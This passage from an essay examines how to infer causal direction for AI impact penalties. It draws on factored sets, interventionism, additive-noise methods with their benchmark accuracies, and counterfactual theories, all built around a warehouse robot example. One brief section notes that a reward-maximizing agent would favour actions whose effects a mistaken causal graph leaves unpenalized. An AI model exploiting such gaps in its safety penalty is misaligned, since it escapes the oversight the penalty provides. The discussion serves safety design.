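Garrabrant and colleagues turn a causal graph into a factored set by giving each variable one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. In the warehouse, the order is one factor. The robot has two factors, one for what it would do if the order were 1 and one for what it would do if the order were 0. The crew also has two. If the robot drops one vase in ten, its grip is another factor. A vase left on the belt always breaks and the log always matches the vase, so the vase and the log add no further factors.

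| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Order O | order |
| Lift A | order, robot's two responses |
| Load N | order, crew's two responses |
| Vase V | order, robot's two responses, grip |
| Log L | order, robot's two responses, grip |

The lift is strictly before the vase's state and the log. The histories of the lift and the load both include the order, but neither history contains the other, so neither variable is before the other. Once the order is known, the lift depends only on the robot's response to it, and the load only on the crew's response. These responses are separate factors, so the lift and the load are orthogonal given the order. A penalty on everything strictly after the lift would count the vase and ignore the load, even if the crew loaded the belt a minute after the robot moved.

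Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in their construction, one variable is strictly before another exactly when the second is a descendant of the first. But here we took the factors from the graph, so the direction we read from the histories is only the one we put into the graph.

Inferring the direction from records alone is harder. The two-bit proof requires the chance of a mismatch to be the same for both values of the earlier variable. It doesn't apply to the lift and the vase's state, because they mismatch in 10% of shifts with a lift and in none without. It would apply to a camera that misreads one vase in ten, whether the vase is intact or broken. We could then infer from the camera's records that the vase's state comes before the log.

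### What "before" gives an impact penalty

Containment of histories determines which variables come before others, but it doesn't imply that one brings about another. Suppose the robot becomes perfectly obedient, so that it lifts exactly when the order is 1. The lift's history then contains only the order, while the load's history contains both the order and the crew's responses. The lift is therefore strictly before the load, and the penalty for the load returns.

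This doesn't contradict the result about descendants, because that result requires every variable to have factors of its own, and the obedient robot's action has none. The same would be true of the output of any deterministic program. Forecasts made before the act can cause a similar problem, as a later section explains.

One repair is to keep the robot's two responses as factors and give disobedience a probability of zero. The lift's history then includes them again, and the load no longer comes after the lift. But no record of an obedient robot could justify this choice. The choice relies on the modeller's judgement that the robot could have acted differently while the order and the crew stayed the same, which is very close to the idea of an intervention. Even if the robot disobeyed one order in a thousand, it would take many thousands of shifts to collect useful evidence that it had a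 response of its own.

"Before" also depends on how finely we describe the action. If the robot chooses at random which arm to use, that choice is part of the history of "what the robot does" but not of the vase's state. "What the robot does" is then not before the vase's state, although "whether the robot lifts" still is. A less detailed variable is always before a more detailed version of itself. For example, whether the load is heavy is before its exact weight but doesn't cause it. Garrabrant wants this feature because he hopes to model agents that reason about simplified versions of themselves, but it would be an odd basis for a penalty.

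A more promising approach is to vary the factors. Garrabrant told Filan that a factored set can serve as a theory of intervention, because we can change one factor and leave the others alone. Changing the robot's response to the current order can change the lift, the vase and the log, but never the order or the load. This gives the right penalty if we can identify which factors belong to the robot. In the same interview, Garrabrant said he felt more confused about how to define an agent within this framework than he had before developing it.

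### Coincidences and the choice of factors

The method treats independence in the data as orthogonality, which is risky when probabilities happen to balance. Suppose only the lifts and the loads are logged, not the work order. The lift and the load mismatch on 26% of shifts whether or not the robot lifts, and also on 26% whether the load is heavy or light. The two-bit proof then places each strictly before the other, which is a contradiction.

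Since both can't be true, no factored set fits the data. Garrabrant advised Filan to look for such contradictions. This one arises because the two orders are equally common. If 60% of orders were 1, neither independence would hold, and the two-bit proof would give no direction. That would be correct, since the lift and the load don't cause each other. Garrabrant concedes that his framework, like Pearl's, is unsuited to probabilities such as one half, although people often assign them when they have no reason to favour either outcome. He has suggested adding rules about symmetry but has not worked out the consequences.

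Records from varied conditions would also help. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an independence is structural if it persists throughout even a small range of probabilities for the factors, provided that all of them can vary. The earlier example of G, H and K is continuous, so the proof doesn't cover it, but the same idea helps there. We can't tell from a single set of records whether to describe the process by G and H or by G and K. If the variance of H's noise doubles, G and H remain independent given the snapshot before, but G and K become dependent given the snapshot after. This favours the original description and its direction.

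*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) raises a broader doubt about relying on conditional independence as systems become more complex, since structural principles only sometimes justify exact independences. Factored sets can represent variables that determine one another exactly, but the doubt still applies to them. The two-bit proof needs an exact independence, and a finite sample can only show an approximate one. Garrabrant thinks inferring time this way makes most sense for trials we can repeat a very large number of times.

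The theorem also depends on the restriction to finite sets. In an infinite string of independent random bits, the events "all zeros" and "all ones" are always independent, because at least one of them must have probability zero. But both events depend on every bit, so their histories overlap completely and the theorem fails. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the theorem to infinite cases by fixing in advance which events have probability zero. It also applies the theory to structural causal models to find a causal direction in a toy setting.

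Even in the finite case, Garrabrant's 2021 paper left open whether any procedure could always decide if a claim about order follows from a list of orthogonality facts. If one factored set fits the facts, infinitely many do, because we can always add hidden factors. Checking them one at a time could refute a claim, but couldn't establish it unless we knew a limit on how large a set we need to check.

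During the talk, the mathematician David Spivak asked how Garrabrant could know that the Game of Life factors into its starting cells. Garrabrant replied that he had defined the factorization himself, and that there were an enormous number of others. In a reversible version of the game, where the final grid also determines the starting grid, we could just as well use the final cells as factors. "Before" would then run from the last step to the first. To prefer the starting cells, we need a reason to think that they vary independently and the final cells do not.

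## Reading direction from the independence of causes

Garrabrant's method needs variables that vary independently. A natural way to look for them is to change one variable on purpose and see which others change with it. The philosopher James Woodward makes this the test for causation itself. In *Flagpoles anyone?* (2022), he gives a simple version in which X causes Y if and only if it is possible to intervene on X and some such intervention would change Y. The intervention may affect Y only by changing X, and must not share a cause with Y. Nobody has to carry it out, since the test concerns what would happen if someone did.

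For example, sawing two metres off a flagpole shortens its shadow, but blocking the sunlight with a screen changes the shadow without changing the pole's height. So the pole's height causes the shadow's length, not the reverse.

That is the right answer, but an intervention is itself a cause, like the coin in the warehouse trial, so the test presupposes causal direction. The philosopher Phil Dowe complained that interventionism therefore "doesn't tell us what the direction of causation is". Papineau (2021), in *The Causal Structure of Reality*, is more sympathetic but thinks the approach "does not go deep enough". A definition of intervention that already mentions causes can't fully explain how scientists infer causes from correlations alone.

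Woodward accepts that his test doesn't define causal direction in non-causal terms, and he doesn't try to. Instead, he looks for ordinary features of the world that support causal direction and explain why people can often find it without experimenting. He concentrates on two kinds of independence:

- Separate causes vary independently. If two variables don't affect each other and share no cause, they are statistically independent.
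- The value of a cause is independent of the rule that links it to its effect. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, continues to hold whatever masses and distances we apply it to.

Neither condition mentions time. Woodward thinks both hold widely in our world, though not in every system or every conceivable world. Both mention causes, so using them to define causal direction would be circular. But we can still use them to find it, by working out what each possible direction would imply and comparing that with the records. This is enough for a designer who only wants to know which way a causal arrow points, but it doesn't explain what makes the arrow point that way.

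### The flagpole

The flagpole, which Carl Hempel discussed in 1965, is a standard puzzle about explanation. Given any two of the pole's height, the shadow's length and the sun's angle above the ground, we can calculate the third. Yet people think that the height explains the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel put this down to human psychology, while Woodward thinks the difference lies in the world.

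Suppose we record two poles at two times of day, with equal numbers of records for each combination:

| Height of pole | Angle of sun | Length of shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 45° | 5 m |
| 5 m | 27° | 10 m |
| 10 m | 45° | 10 m |
| 10 m | 27° | 20 m |

Height and angle are independent, because both heights are equally common at each angle. Shadow length varies with angle, averaging 7.5 m when the sun is at 45° and 15 m when it is at 27°. If shadow length and angle were separate causes of height, they should be independent. So height and angle are the causes, and shadow length is their effect.

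This is the collider pattern from the discussion of Pearl's procedure, but Woodward's argument needs a weaker assumption. He considers only two possibilities, that height and angle cause the shadow or that shadow and angle cause the height. He therefore needs to assume only that separate causes are independent, and doesn't need faithfulness.

Observing a single pole over a day leads to the same conclusion. The shadow and the angle both change, but the height we calculate from them stays the same. This would be a remarkable coincidence if shadow and angle were separate causes of the height, but it is expected if the height is a cause.

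The argument can fail when somebody plans the outcome. Woodward discusses a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which the maker of a pole wants it to cast a shadow of a certain length. Woodward says that the maker's intention, not the shadow, causes the height. But suppose a builder works in towns where the midday sun stands at either 45° or 27°. For each pole, he chooses a midday shadow of 10 m or 20 m without regard to the town, then cuts the pole to fit. He makes poles of 10 m and 20 m in the 45° towns, and poles of 5 m and 10 m in the 27° towns. The shadow's length is then independent of the sun's angle but the pole's height is not, so the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that the shadow causes the height.

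The original two possibilities leave out the case where the builder looks at the sun before cutting the pole. The sun's angle and the shadow length he wants then both affect the pole's height. If we don't record the length he wants, the actual shadow takes its place in the statistics and looks like a cause of the height. An agent that plans for outcomes could often produce this pattern. A penalty on the inferred descendants of its actions would then miss the outcomes it deliberately brought about.

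Causal direction can also depend on what is free to vary. Woodward compares two samples of gas, each in a heat bath that sets its temperature. If the gas is in a rigid container, volume and temperature vary independently from one sample to the next, and together they cause the pressure. If the gas is under a movable piston with a weight on top, the weight sets the pressure. Pressure and temperature then vary independently, and together they cause the volume. PV = nRT holds in both cases, so the law doesn't determine the causal direction. If a container is rigid only because its piston is locked, a causal graph drawn for it will therefore be wrong after an agent unlocks the piston.

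### Two variables and additive noise

In the flagpole case, we observe all three variables. Machine learning researchers apply the same idea when they observe only two, by treating the noise as the other cause.

Suppose a robot puts X parcels in an empty bin, where X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A passing worker then adds one more parcel half the time, whatever the robot did. Y is the total, so

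Y = X + noise

where the noise is 0 or 1. Knowing X gives no information about the noise. To try the opposite direction, we write X = g(Y) + backward noise, where g can be any function of the total.

| Total Y | Possible values of X | Backward noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one possible value |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | two possible values |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | two possible values |
| 3 | 2 | one possible value |

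X is certain when the total is 0 or 3, but not when it is 1 or 2. The backward noise therefore depends on Y, and no choice of g can change this. The cause and the noise can be independent only in the direction from X to Y, so we infer that X causes Y.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, describe how to do this with real measurements:

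1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and record the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.
2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
3. Repeat both steps with X and Y exchanged.
4. Choose the direction in which the residuals depend less on the supposed cause.

They prove that a version of this procedure finds the right direction as the records accumulate, if the noise is additive and independent in exactly one direction and some technical conditions hold. They also assume that one variable causes the other, with no common cause, feedback or selection bias.

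Garrabrant's two bits also fit this pattern if we count 1 + 1 as 0 and treat the flip as the noise. The lift and the vase's state still don't fit it, because the robot can only drop a vase it has lifted, so the noise depends on the cause.

The main exception is a straight-line relationship in which both the cause and the noise have a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose again that Y = X + noise, but now X and the noise are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The same records also fit

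X = 0.5Y + backward noise

where the backward noise is normal with variance 0.5 and independent of Y. More generally, if Y = αX + noise, the backward slope is

ασ_X² / (α²σ_X² + σ_noise²)

where σ_X² and σ_noise² are the variances of X and the noise. No number of records could separate the two equations, although they disagree about interventions. If someone set Y to 2, the average of X would stay at 0 if X causes Y, but would rise to 1 if Y causes X.

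Most departures from this case make the direction recoverable. A straight-line relationship is enough if the variables aren't normal, and a curved relationship with additive noise is usually enough even if they are. Mooij and colleagues also cite a proof that the direction can be recovered from normal variables if the outside terms have equal variances. In the example, those variances are 1 and 1 forwards but 2 and 0.5 backwards, so this test picks the right direction. But the test depends on the units, because measuring Y on a different scale would make the forward variances unequal too.

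### Independence as a definition of direction

So far, independence has served as evidence of direction. Two philosophers have instead argued that direction consists of some kind of independence.

Woodward credits much of his treatment of the flagpole to Daniel Hausman's *Causal Asymmetries* (1998). Hausman calls two events causally connected if one causes the other or they share a cause. In his account, causes differ from effects because the effects of a common cause are causally connected, while the causes of a single effect are not. This resembles the fork asymmetry but concerns causal connections rather than correlations. Hausman separately assumes that causally connected events are usually correlated, so cancelling paths, as in the thrombosis example, do not undermine his definition.

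On Woodward's reading, Hausman's account has a less attractive consequence: if an event doesn't have two independent causes, there is no fact about the direction of causation involving it. Woodward replies that an event's only cause is still its cause, provided that intervening on that cause would change the event. This seems right, but it brings back the notion of intervention, which Hausman's account was meant to do without.

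Papineau's short definition of causation in terms of correlations, which he rejected because of cancelling paths, was an adaptation of Hausman's account. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, puts a different one in its place. It begins with laws, written as a system of equations, and doesn't assume that they have a direction. For example, school funding S might depend on parental income P through

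S = aP + e

where e stands for everything else that affects funding. We could equally write P = S/a − e/a. But if e is independent of P, then −e/a is not independent of S, because e is part of what determines S. Papineau proposes that causal direction is the order of the equations in which the outside terms are independent.

The normal case is a problem for this proposal, because both orders have independent outside terms. Papineau answers that the correct system must also be "expandable". Whenever other variables are correlated with those in the system, we must be able to add equations for them while keeping all the outside terms independent. He hypothesizes that every system with the wrong order will fail this test.

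The hypothesis seems to be false. Take the normal example again, and suppose that the noise in Y is the sum of two independent normal variables, W and R, each with variance 0.5. If we record W as well, the true causal arrows are X → Y ← W. But we can still start with Y, keep the backward equation for X, and add

W = 0.5Y − 0.5X + a third outside term

where the third term is (W − R)/2. It is independent of Y and of the backward noise, so the wrong system has expanded successfully. The same method works for any number of jointly normal variables in any order.

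In this wrong system, W and X are independent only because two paths between them cancel exactly, so Papineau could exclude it by forbidding exact cancellation. But he moved from correlations to equations precisely to allow cancellation, as in the pill example. He could instead say that the backward noise isn't a real outside influence, since it is only a mixture of X and the true noise. That is plausible, but it requires a way to tell real influences from mixtures. The same difficulty arose in choosing between G and H and the mixture K, and in choosing the starting cells of the Game of Life over the final ones.

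The trouble remains even when the equations aren't restricted to straight lines. Mooij and colleagues show that if the equations can take any form, we can construct a suitable independent noise term for two continuous variables in either direction. That is why their method requires additive noise. The independence of the outside terms determines a direction only if we also limit which equations count as laws, or which outside terms count as real.

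### What a cause reveals about its mechanism

Woodward's other condition was that the value of a cause is independent of the rule, or mechanism, linking it to its effect. Put another common way, neither carries information about the other. The easiest way to use this condition is to compare records from before and after some change.

Suppose the robot lifts a vase on half of all shifts and drops one in ten of the vases it lifts. A policy change then reduces lifting to a fifth of shifts. A lifted vase still survives 90% of the time, because the policy doesn't affect the robot's grip. But among broken vases, the share that the robot had lifted falls from 9% to 2%. Only the probability of the vase's state given the lift stays the same, which suggests that the lift is the cause.

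Such changes can also reveal a common cause. Suppose the share of shifts with O = 1 rises from 50% to 80%. The probability of a heavy load given a lift rises from 0.74 to 0.78, and that of a lift given a heavy load from 0.74 to 0.85. Both probabilities change, so we shouldn't conclude that either the lift or the load causes the other. We would still have to check that nobody had changed the way the crew works, since that could also change them.

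Woodward describes how the economist Kevin Hoover applied this reasoning to the money supply and the price level. If the money supply causes prices, the relation from money to prices should still hold when the Federal Reserve changes its policy on the money supply. Hoover found that it didn't, and found evidence that prices affect the money supply instead.

Some methods try to detect this independence in a single set of records. Suppose Y = X², and X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the values of X lie below 0.5 and produce values of Y below 0.25, so Y is crowded near zero. In the forward direction, the even spread of X is unrelated to the shape of the curve. In the backward direction, X is the square root of Y, and the square root curve is steepest where Y is most crowded, so it spreads the values out into an even distribution. Unless this match between the curve and the crowding is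 a coincidence, X is the cause. Mooij and colleagues call this approach information-geometric causal inference. It was designed for relationships without noise, where there are no residuals to test.

Woodward raises the objection that some real mechanisms, such as a roulette wheel, do turn uneven inputs into even outputs. He replies that a roulette wheel does this for almost any distribution of starting conditions, so it isn't adjusted to one in particular. This reply is good when we have seen the wheel work under many conditions. With one set of records, we can't tell whether a curve would flatten other distributions too, and Woodward admits that inferring stability from a single distribution carries an extra risk.

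### Accuracy on real pairs

To test such methods, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction they could justify independently, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. They drew the pairs from 37 datasets and gave less weight to pairs that shared a dataset. The collection has since grown to 108 pairs, and researchers still use it. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports results for two versions of a statistical test that can leave a pair undecided. *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* (Glushkovsky, 2026) uses a method that assumes the effect clusters around a single value once the cause is fixed.

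| Test | Real pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mooij and colleagues, original additive-noise method | 100 | 63% ± 10 |
| *Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, two versions | 98 | 66.3% and 54.1% |
| Glushkovsky, simple and size-adaptive tuning | 99 | 82.7% and 84.4% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Mooij and colleagues therefore concluded only that some methods could tell cause from effect, and said they would need more pairs for statistically significant results. Their additive-noise methods that tested residuals for independence did better on some simulated data, reaching up to 85% accuracy, even though the simulations broke several of the method's assumptions.

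Information-geometric methods were less reliable. Earlier work had reported accuracies of around 80%, but these fell on the larger collection, and adding a little noise to the data lowered two of the original versions to chance accuracy. One of the better versions compared each variable's standard deviation with its range. It did well on the real pairs but no better than chance on the simulated ones, so it may have been detecting a peculiarity of the collection rather than a general sign of causation.

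In the 2025 test, both versions were right about 70% of the time when they gave an answer. The undecided pairs had an average correlation of 0.49, which the paper interprets as a sign of a strong linear relationship. This fits the theory, since direction is hardest to find when the relationship is nearly linear.

The 2026 figures are much higher, and Glushkovsky quotes 81.6% and 82.0% for two other recent methods that allow the amount of noise to vary with the cause. But his own figures are the top scores from a search over ten grid sizes, ten levels of smoothing and seventeen ways of measuring the difference between distributions. The best of so many combinations will probably do less well on new pairs. His lead over the other methods is also only two or three pairs in a hundred.

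All these tests are easier than the problem facing the designer of an impact penalty, because in every pair one variable causes the other. A designer must also consider the possibility that neither variable causes the other, as with the lift and the load. Mooij and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods can distinguish a causal link from a common cause.

### What a wrong arrow does to a penalty

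How much a wrong arrow changes the penalty depends on where it is in the graph. This example uses the original warehouse figures, where the vase always matches the lift and the log always matches the vase. The penalty for lifting is the sum of the gaps between do(A = 1) and do(A = 0), with β = 1. Each row below reverses at most one arrow.

| Arrow reversed | Variables counted as effects of the lift | Penalty |
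|---|---|---|
| None | Vase, log | 2 |
| Order → load | Vase, log | 2 |
| Vase → log | Vase | 1 |
| Lift → vase | None | 0 |
| Order → lift | Order, load, vase, log | 3.28 |

Reversing the arrow between order and load is again harmless. Reversing the arrow between order and lift brings back the false penalties for the order and the load. Reversing the arrow between lift and vase is the worst mistake, because the robot is then not penalized for anything it does to the vase.

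Even a fairly accurate method would make several such mistakes in a larger graph. Suppose a designer uses it on 20 separate links, and its errors are independent. At an accuracy of 84.4%, it will get about three arrows wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 are right is about 3%. At 63%, it will get seven or eight wrong on average.

Knowing which event came first can correct some of these errors, such as a reversed arrow between order and lift, but not an error about two events with the same timestamp.

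The average accuracy may also understate the harm, because an agent that maximizes its reward won't encounter the errors at random. If the graph wrongly omits an effect, actions with that effect are penalized too little, and the agent has a reason to choose them more often.

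## Deriving direction from physics and from the agent's standpoint

Several of the accounts so far needed a reason to treat some things as free to vary but not others, such as the starting cells of the Game of Life but not the final ones. Physics might supply that reason, but physicists and philosophers commonly hold that its basic laws are symmetric in time, meaning that if they allow a process, they also allow its reverse. A film of two colliding billiard balls obeys Newton's laws whether we play it forwards or backwards.

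Such laws tie the present to the past as tightly as to the future. Suppose a parcel slides along a frictionless track at 1 metre per second and is now at the 5-metre mark. If it were at the 6-metre mark instead, moving at the same speed, it would be a metre further along one second from now and would have been a metre further along one second ago. The equation provides no basis for calling only the later difference an effect.

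In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike for any stretch of time. Under such laws, if the robot had left the vase on the belt, the world would have been at least slightly different at every earlier moment. A penalty on everything that would have been different would therefore include differences throughout all of history.

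### Small breaches of law

The philosopher David Lewis noticed that people rarely reason from a change in the present to a change in the past. If he were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow, but it is hard to say anything definite about how yesterday would have been different. He thought this one-way counterfactual dependence explains why effects don't normally precede their causes, and why the future seems open and the past fixed.

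People sometimes argue backwards from a supposed event to what must have happened earlier. In an example that Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. We could conclude that if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. We could also argue that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls the second argument backtracking. He thinks counterfactuals are vague enough for either conclusion to be right in some contexts, but he treats the one without backtracking as standard. The false penalty for the load relies on the backtracking argument that if the robot had not lifted, the order would probably have been 0, so the load would probably have been light.

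We could rule out backtracking by defining the counterfactual so that it copies the actual past until shortly before the action, changes the action, and then follows the laws from there. Lewis agrees that this often works, but he objects that it rules out time travel, precognition and faster-than-light particles regardless of the evidence. He wants causal direction to come from facts about the world.

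His own method is to find the world most similar to ours in which the action doesn't happen. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, explains it using an egg that Gretta cracks into a hot pan at 8:00. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of our laws. The second is to maximize the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly. There are three main ways to construct a world in which Gretta doesn't crack the egg:

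| Construction | Violation of our laws | Perfect match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the laws throughout | None | At no time |
| Break a law just before 8:00, then follow the laws forwards | Small: a few extra neurons fire | All times before the violation |
| Break a law at 8:05, then follow the laws backwards | Large, according to Lewis | All times after the violation |

Lewis thought the third world needed a large violation because cracking the egg leaves traces. By 8:05, Gretta remembers cracking it, bits of it are stuck to the pan, and a neighbour may have filmed it. A world without the cracking would apparently have to acquire all of these traces at once. That makes the second world the closest to ours, and its past matches ours until just before 8:00.

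Elga argues that the third world needs only a small violation. Suppose we reverse the motion of every particle at 8:05, when the egg is cooked. The egg would uncook, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air would converge to throw it back into its shell. This requires almost perfect coordination. If we also move a few molecules in the pan, they bump into their neighbours differently, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan.

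The same small change therefore works without the reversal. If we move those few molecules at 8:05 and follow the laws backwards, we reach a past in which nobody cracked the egg. False traces of the cracking are already there before 8:05, so no large violation has to create them. Lewis's criteria then don't favor the world with a different future over the world with a different past.

Elga's objection applies to processes whose parts interact strongly, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering. It surely also applies to a vase breaking at the end of a conveyor belt.

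Even without this objection, Lewis's causal direction would have exceptions. He thinks it might fail near a black hole or in a time machine. He also lets the counterfactual past differ from the actual past just before an action, since a match a foot from the striking surface needs time to reach it. And the direction depends on the standard way of reading counterfactuals, which a conversation can change.

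### A low-entropy beginning

As we trace Elga's altered history back in time, the egg sits in the pan and cools. Viewed forward in time, a cooked egg that was never raw warms up by itself. The laws of motion allow this, but thermodynamics makes it extremely unlikely. A system's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of its particles fit its large-scale description. In our world, entropy was very low in the distant past and has been rising since, whereas in the altered history the entropy of the egg's surroundings increases towards the past.

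The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer exclude such histories by requiring that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Albert regards this requirement, known as the Past Hypothesis, as a law. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Albert's account misconstrues the asymmetry it is meant to explain, but calls it the most influential account of why counterfactual dependence runs one way.

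In *Backward Causation* (2022), Stradis reconstructs Albert's version. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To estimate what would have happened without the first event:

1. Take the present large-scale state of the world and change it just enough to remove the event.
2. Give equal weight to all the microscopic arrangements that fit this altered state.
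3. Discard those that could not have developed from the low-entropy beginning.
4. Follow the laws from the remaining arrangements, forwards or backwards, to the time of the other event.
5. Work out the share of arrangements in which the other event occurs.

This gives different answers for the past and the future because the present contains records of the past but not of the future. Suppose the robot has just lifted the vase in response to an order, and a printed copy of the order is in the office. Removing the lift leaves the printed copy in place, so almost all the remaining arrangements have a past in which someone issued the order. No comparable record shows that the vase will survive, and it breaks in almost all of these arrangements. The vase's survival therefore depends on the lift, while the order doesn't.

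The answer for the load is also correct, even if the crew loads the belt a minute after the robot moves. The crew has its own copy of the order by the time of the lift. Removing the lift leaves that copy unchanged, so the heavy load still follows. This is true whether or not the designer has logged the order, because the answer depends on the actual state of the warehouse. The designer would still need to know that state to work out the answer.

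In principle, the same reasoning could produce a causal graph. We change one variable at a time, keep the rest of the large-scale state as it was, and see which probabilities change. Changing the order before anyone has received it changes the probabilities for both the lift and the load. Changing the lift affects the vase and the log but not the load. If we set both the lift and the vase, the lift makes no further difference to the log, so there is no direct arrow from the lift to the log. The result is the graph we assumed at the start, except that each variable has a probability for each value instead of an exact equation. Nobody could do this calculation for a real warehouse, but it shows how the arrows might follow from laws that have no direction.

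Albert's account derives causal direction from the low-entropy state at one end of history, not from temporal order. If that state lay at the other end, the same steps would give the opposite direction. But past and future differ in many ways, and Fernandes (2024) warns in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that the difference a method relies on may not be the one that explains causal direction. Albert's answer depends on the Past Hypothesis being a law. If it is only a fact about the early universe, we need some further reason to hold it fixed while letting other facts vary.

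### Could the robot have caused its own order?

Albert's account relies on records, so it allows causation to run backwards where there are none. In Kutach's example, Atlantis existed but left no trace, and someone now keeps their fingers still. If we change the present so that the person clicks their fingers, the new present still contains no trace of Atlantis, and hardly any of the pasts compatible with it include the city. By Albert's test, keeping still probably caused Atlantis to exist. Albert replies that nobody could know this, because without traces we would have no reason to believe in Atlantis.

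Stradis points out that such cases could be everywhere. A carp's splash in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty seems to have left no record either, so almost anything we do today might have caused it.

Two further examples are meant to show that Albert's account would even let us control the past:

- A pianist plays a piece in which the same melody comes before each of two endings. She can't remember whether she has played the melody once or twice, but she always plays the piece correctly. If her choice of ending is the only record, choosing the first ending makes it the case that she has played the melody only once. The example comes from the philosopher Mathias Frisch. Albert replies that this isn't control, because she can't profit from it.
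- A scientist will reward someone if a fly passed their face a moment ago. That person is an expert swatter who swats only when a fly has passed. If the only records are the swatter's behaviour and a screen that it affects, swatting makes it probable both that the fly passed and that the reward will follow. Fernandes designed this example to meet Albert's demand for profit.

Stradis replies that other records almost always exist. A splash makes a wave that startles a dragonfly, which a frog then eats. A well-fed frog is poor evidence of a splash, but traces become more numerous as they become less reliable. Even the pianist's choice must come from something stored in her brain, and light and air currents have also carried traces of her performance out of the room. These records would stay the same if she chose the other ending, so they keep the past fixed.

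In the warehouse, suppose an order reaches only the robot, which deletes it before moving. If the robot's action is the only trace, the order was 1 with probability 0.9 given a lift and 0.1 given no lift. By Albert's test, the lift makes a large difference to the earlier order, and the false penalty of 0.8 returns. Suppose there are also ten weak traces, each of which matches the order 80% of the time, independently of the others. If eight of them indicate that the order was 1, the probability is above 0.9999 with the lift and about 0.998 without it, so the false penalty falls to about 0.002.

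This supports Stradis's view that many weak records can replace one good one. But each of the ten traces comes directly from the order, whereas dragonflies and frogs carry information about the splash only through the wave and other early traces. However many there are, they can't reveal more than those early traces did. Additional later traces slow the loss of information but don't reverse it. Stradis admits that he only assumes events leave several immediate records, and he grants that some microscopic events may not. Computers also delete things thoroughly, so a robot's deleted order could be an exception.

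In Albert's account, causal direction is a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly the present records the past and on which features of the world count as large-scale. Which features count may depend on what creatures like us can detect.

### Influence that nobody can use

Douglas Kutach accepts that we influence the past and tries to explain why this is useless to us. In *The Asymmetry of Influence* (2010), he compares the fixed past to a solid boulder. A boulder is mostly empty space, but we can treat it as solid for most practical purposes.

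Kutach (2010), in *Backtracking Influence*, measures the influence of C on E as

p_C(E) − p_¬C(E)

where the first term is the probability of E that the laws give if we start from a complete physical state containing C, and the second is the probability if C is absent. These states must be enormous. Suppose someone throws a rock into a lake. Even if no influence travels faster than light, the laws give no probability of ripples ten seconds later unless we specify everything within ten light-seconds, or about 3 million kilometres. Kutach compares two such states that differ only in the small region around the thrower.

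This explains why the lift doesn't affect the load. The suspected connection runs from the lift at 9:01 back to the order at 9:00, then forward to the load at 9:02. But if the laws work continuously through time, the complete state at 9:01 already includes everything about 9:00 that matters for 9:02. If we change only the robot and leave the crew and their copy of the order alone, the heavy load still follows. Kutach uses the same reasoning against attempts to influence the past by way of the future.

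That leaves direct influence on the past. If we change the robot at 9:01 and follow the laws backwards, we do get a different past, as we did with Elga's egg. Kutach considers someone who wants a loaf of bread to have been in the oven an hour ago, and gives several reasons why they couldn't make use of this influence:

- They couldn't test whether it worked. All our evidence about the past reaches us through the present state of the world, and once we control for everything else in that state, we have no separate evidence with which to compare trying and not trying.
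- Some influence on the past is trivial. A decision influences the state of the decider's brain a few microseconds earlier, but that is just part of making the decision.
- Some influence comes from a rigged comparison. We could take a past without the loaf, follow the laws forwards to the present, and use the result as our example of "not deciding". The decision then appears to make the difference to the loaf, but only because of the alternative we chose.

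These reasons rest on a physical difference between the two directions. Flipping a light switch has a predictable result later on because our surroundings develop in typical ways towards the future. They develop in very untypical ways towards the past, so our usual rules of thumb about what follows from what no longer apply. Kutach traces this difference to the early universe. The difference would exist without any agents, although he thinks agency explains why we describe it in terms of causes.

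Kutach treats influence as a matter of degree, measured relative to an alternative. "Not throwing the rock" could mean holding it, dropping it or never having had it, and each gives a different number. He thinks only *useful* influence is limited to the future, because on any reasonable measure of influence, no one can pursue goals in the past. This plausibly explains why people treat the past as fixed. But a program that calculates a penalty can count influence whether or not it is useful, so the designer must still exclude useless influence on the past.

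### Evidence and control

Many sensible counterfactuals are also unsuitable for a side-effect penalty. Fernandes proposes evaluating a counterfactual about an event by rewinding to the latest moment when the event was about as likely as not. We then compare the probabilities of other events with and without it, given the history up to that moment.

Suppose Clare is meeting you at a café. If she had failed to arrive, some mishap would probably have occurred beforehand, and she would have sent a message to explain. The method allows this backtracking from her absence to an earlier mishap, but not so much that Clare would never have been your friend. It also requires no violation of the laws of nature.

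In the warehouse, the robot's chance of lifting is 0.5 before the order arrives and 0.9 or 0.1 afterwards, so we go back to just before the order. From there, the lift raises the probability of a heavy load from 0.26 to 0.74, the same gap that produced the false penalty.

Fernandes argues that these counterfactuals show what one event is evidence for, and that they aren't a general guide to control. In her view, philosophers following Lewis are wrong to expect a single relation to cover both evidence and control. Clare's absence is evidence of a mishap, but she can't bring about a mishap by staying at home. An impact penalty needs the relation that matters for control.

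### The standpoint of a deliberating agent

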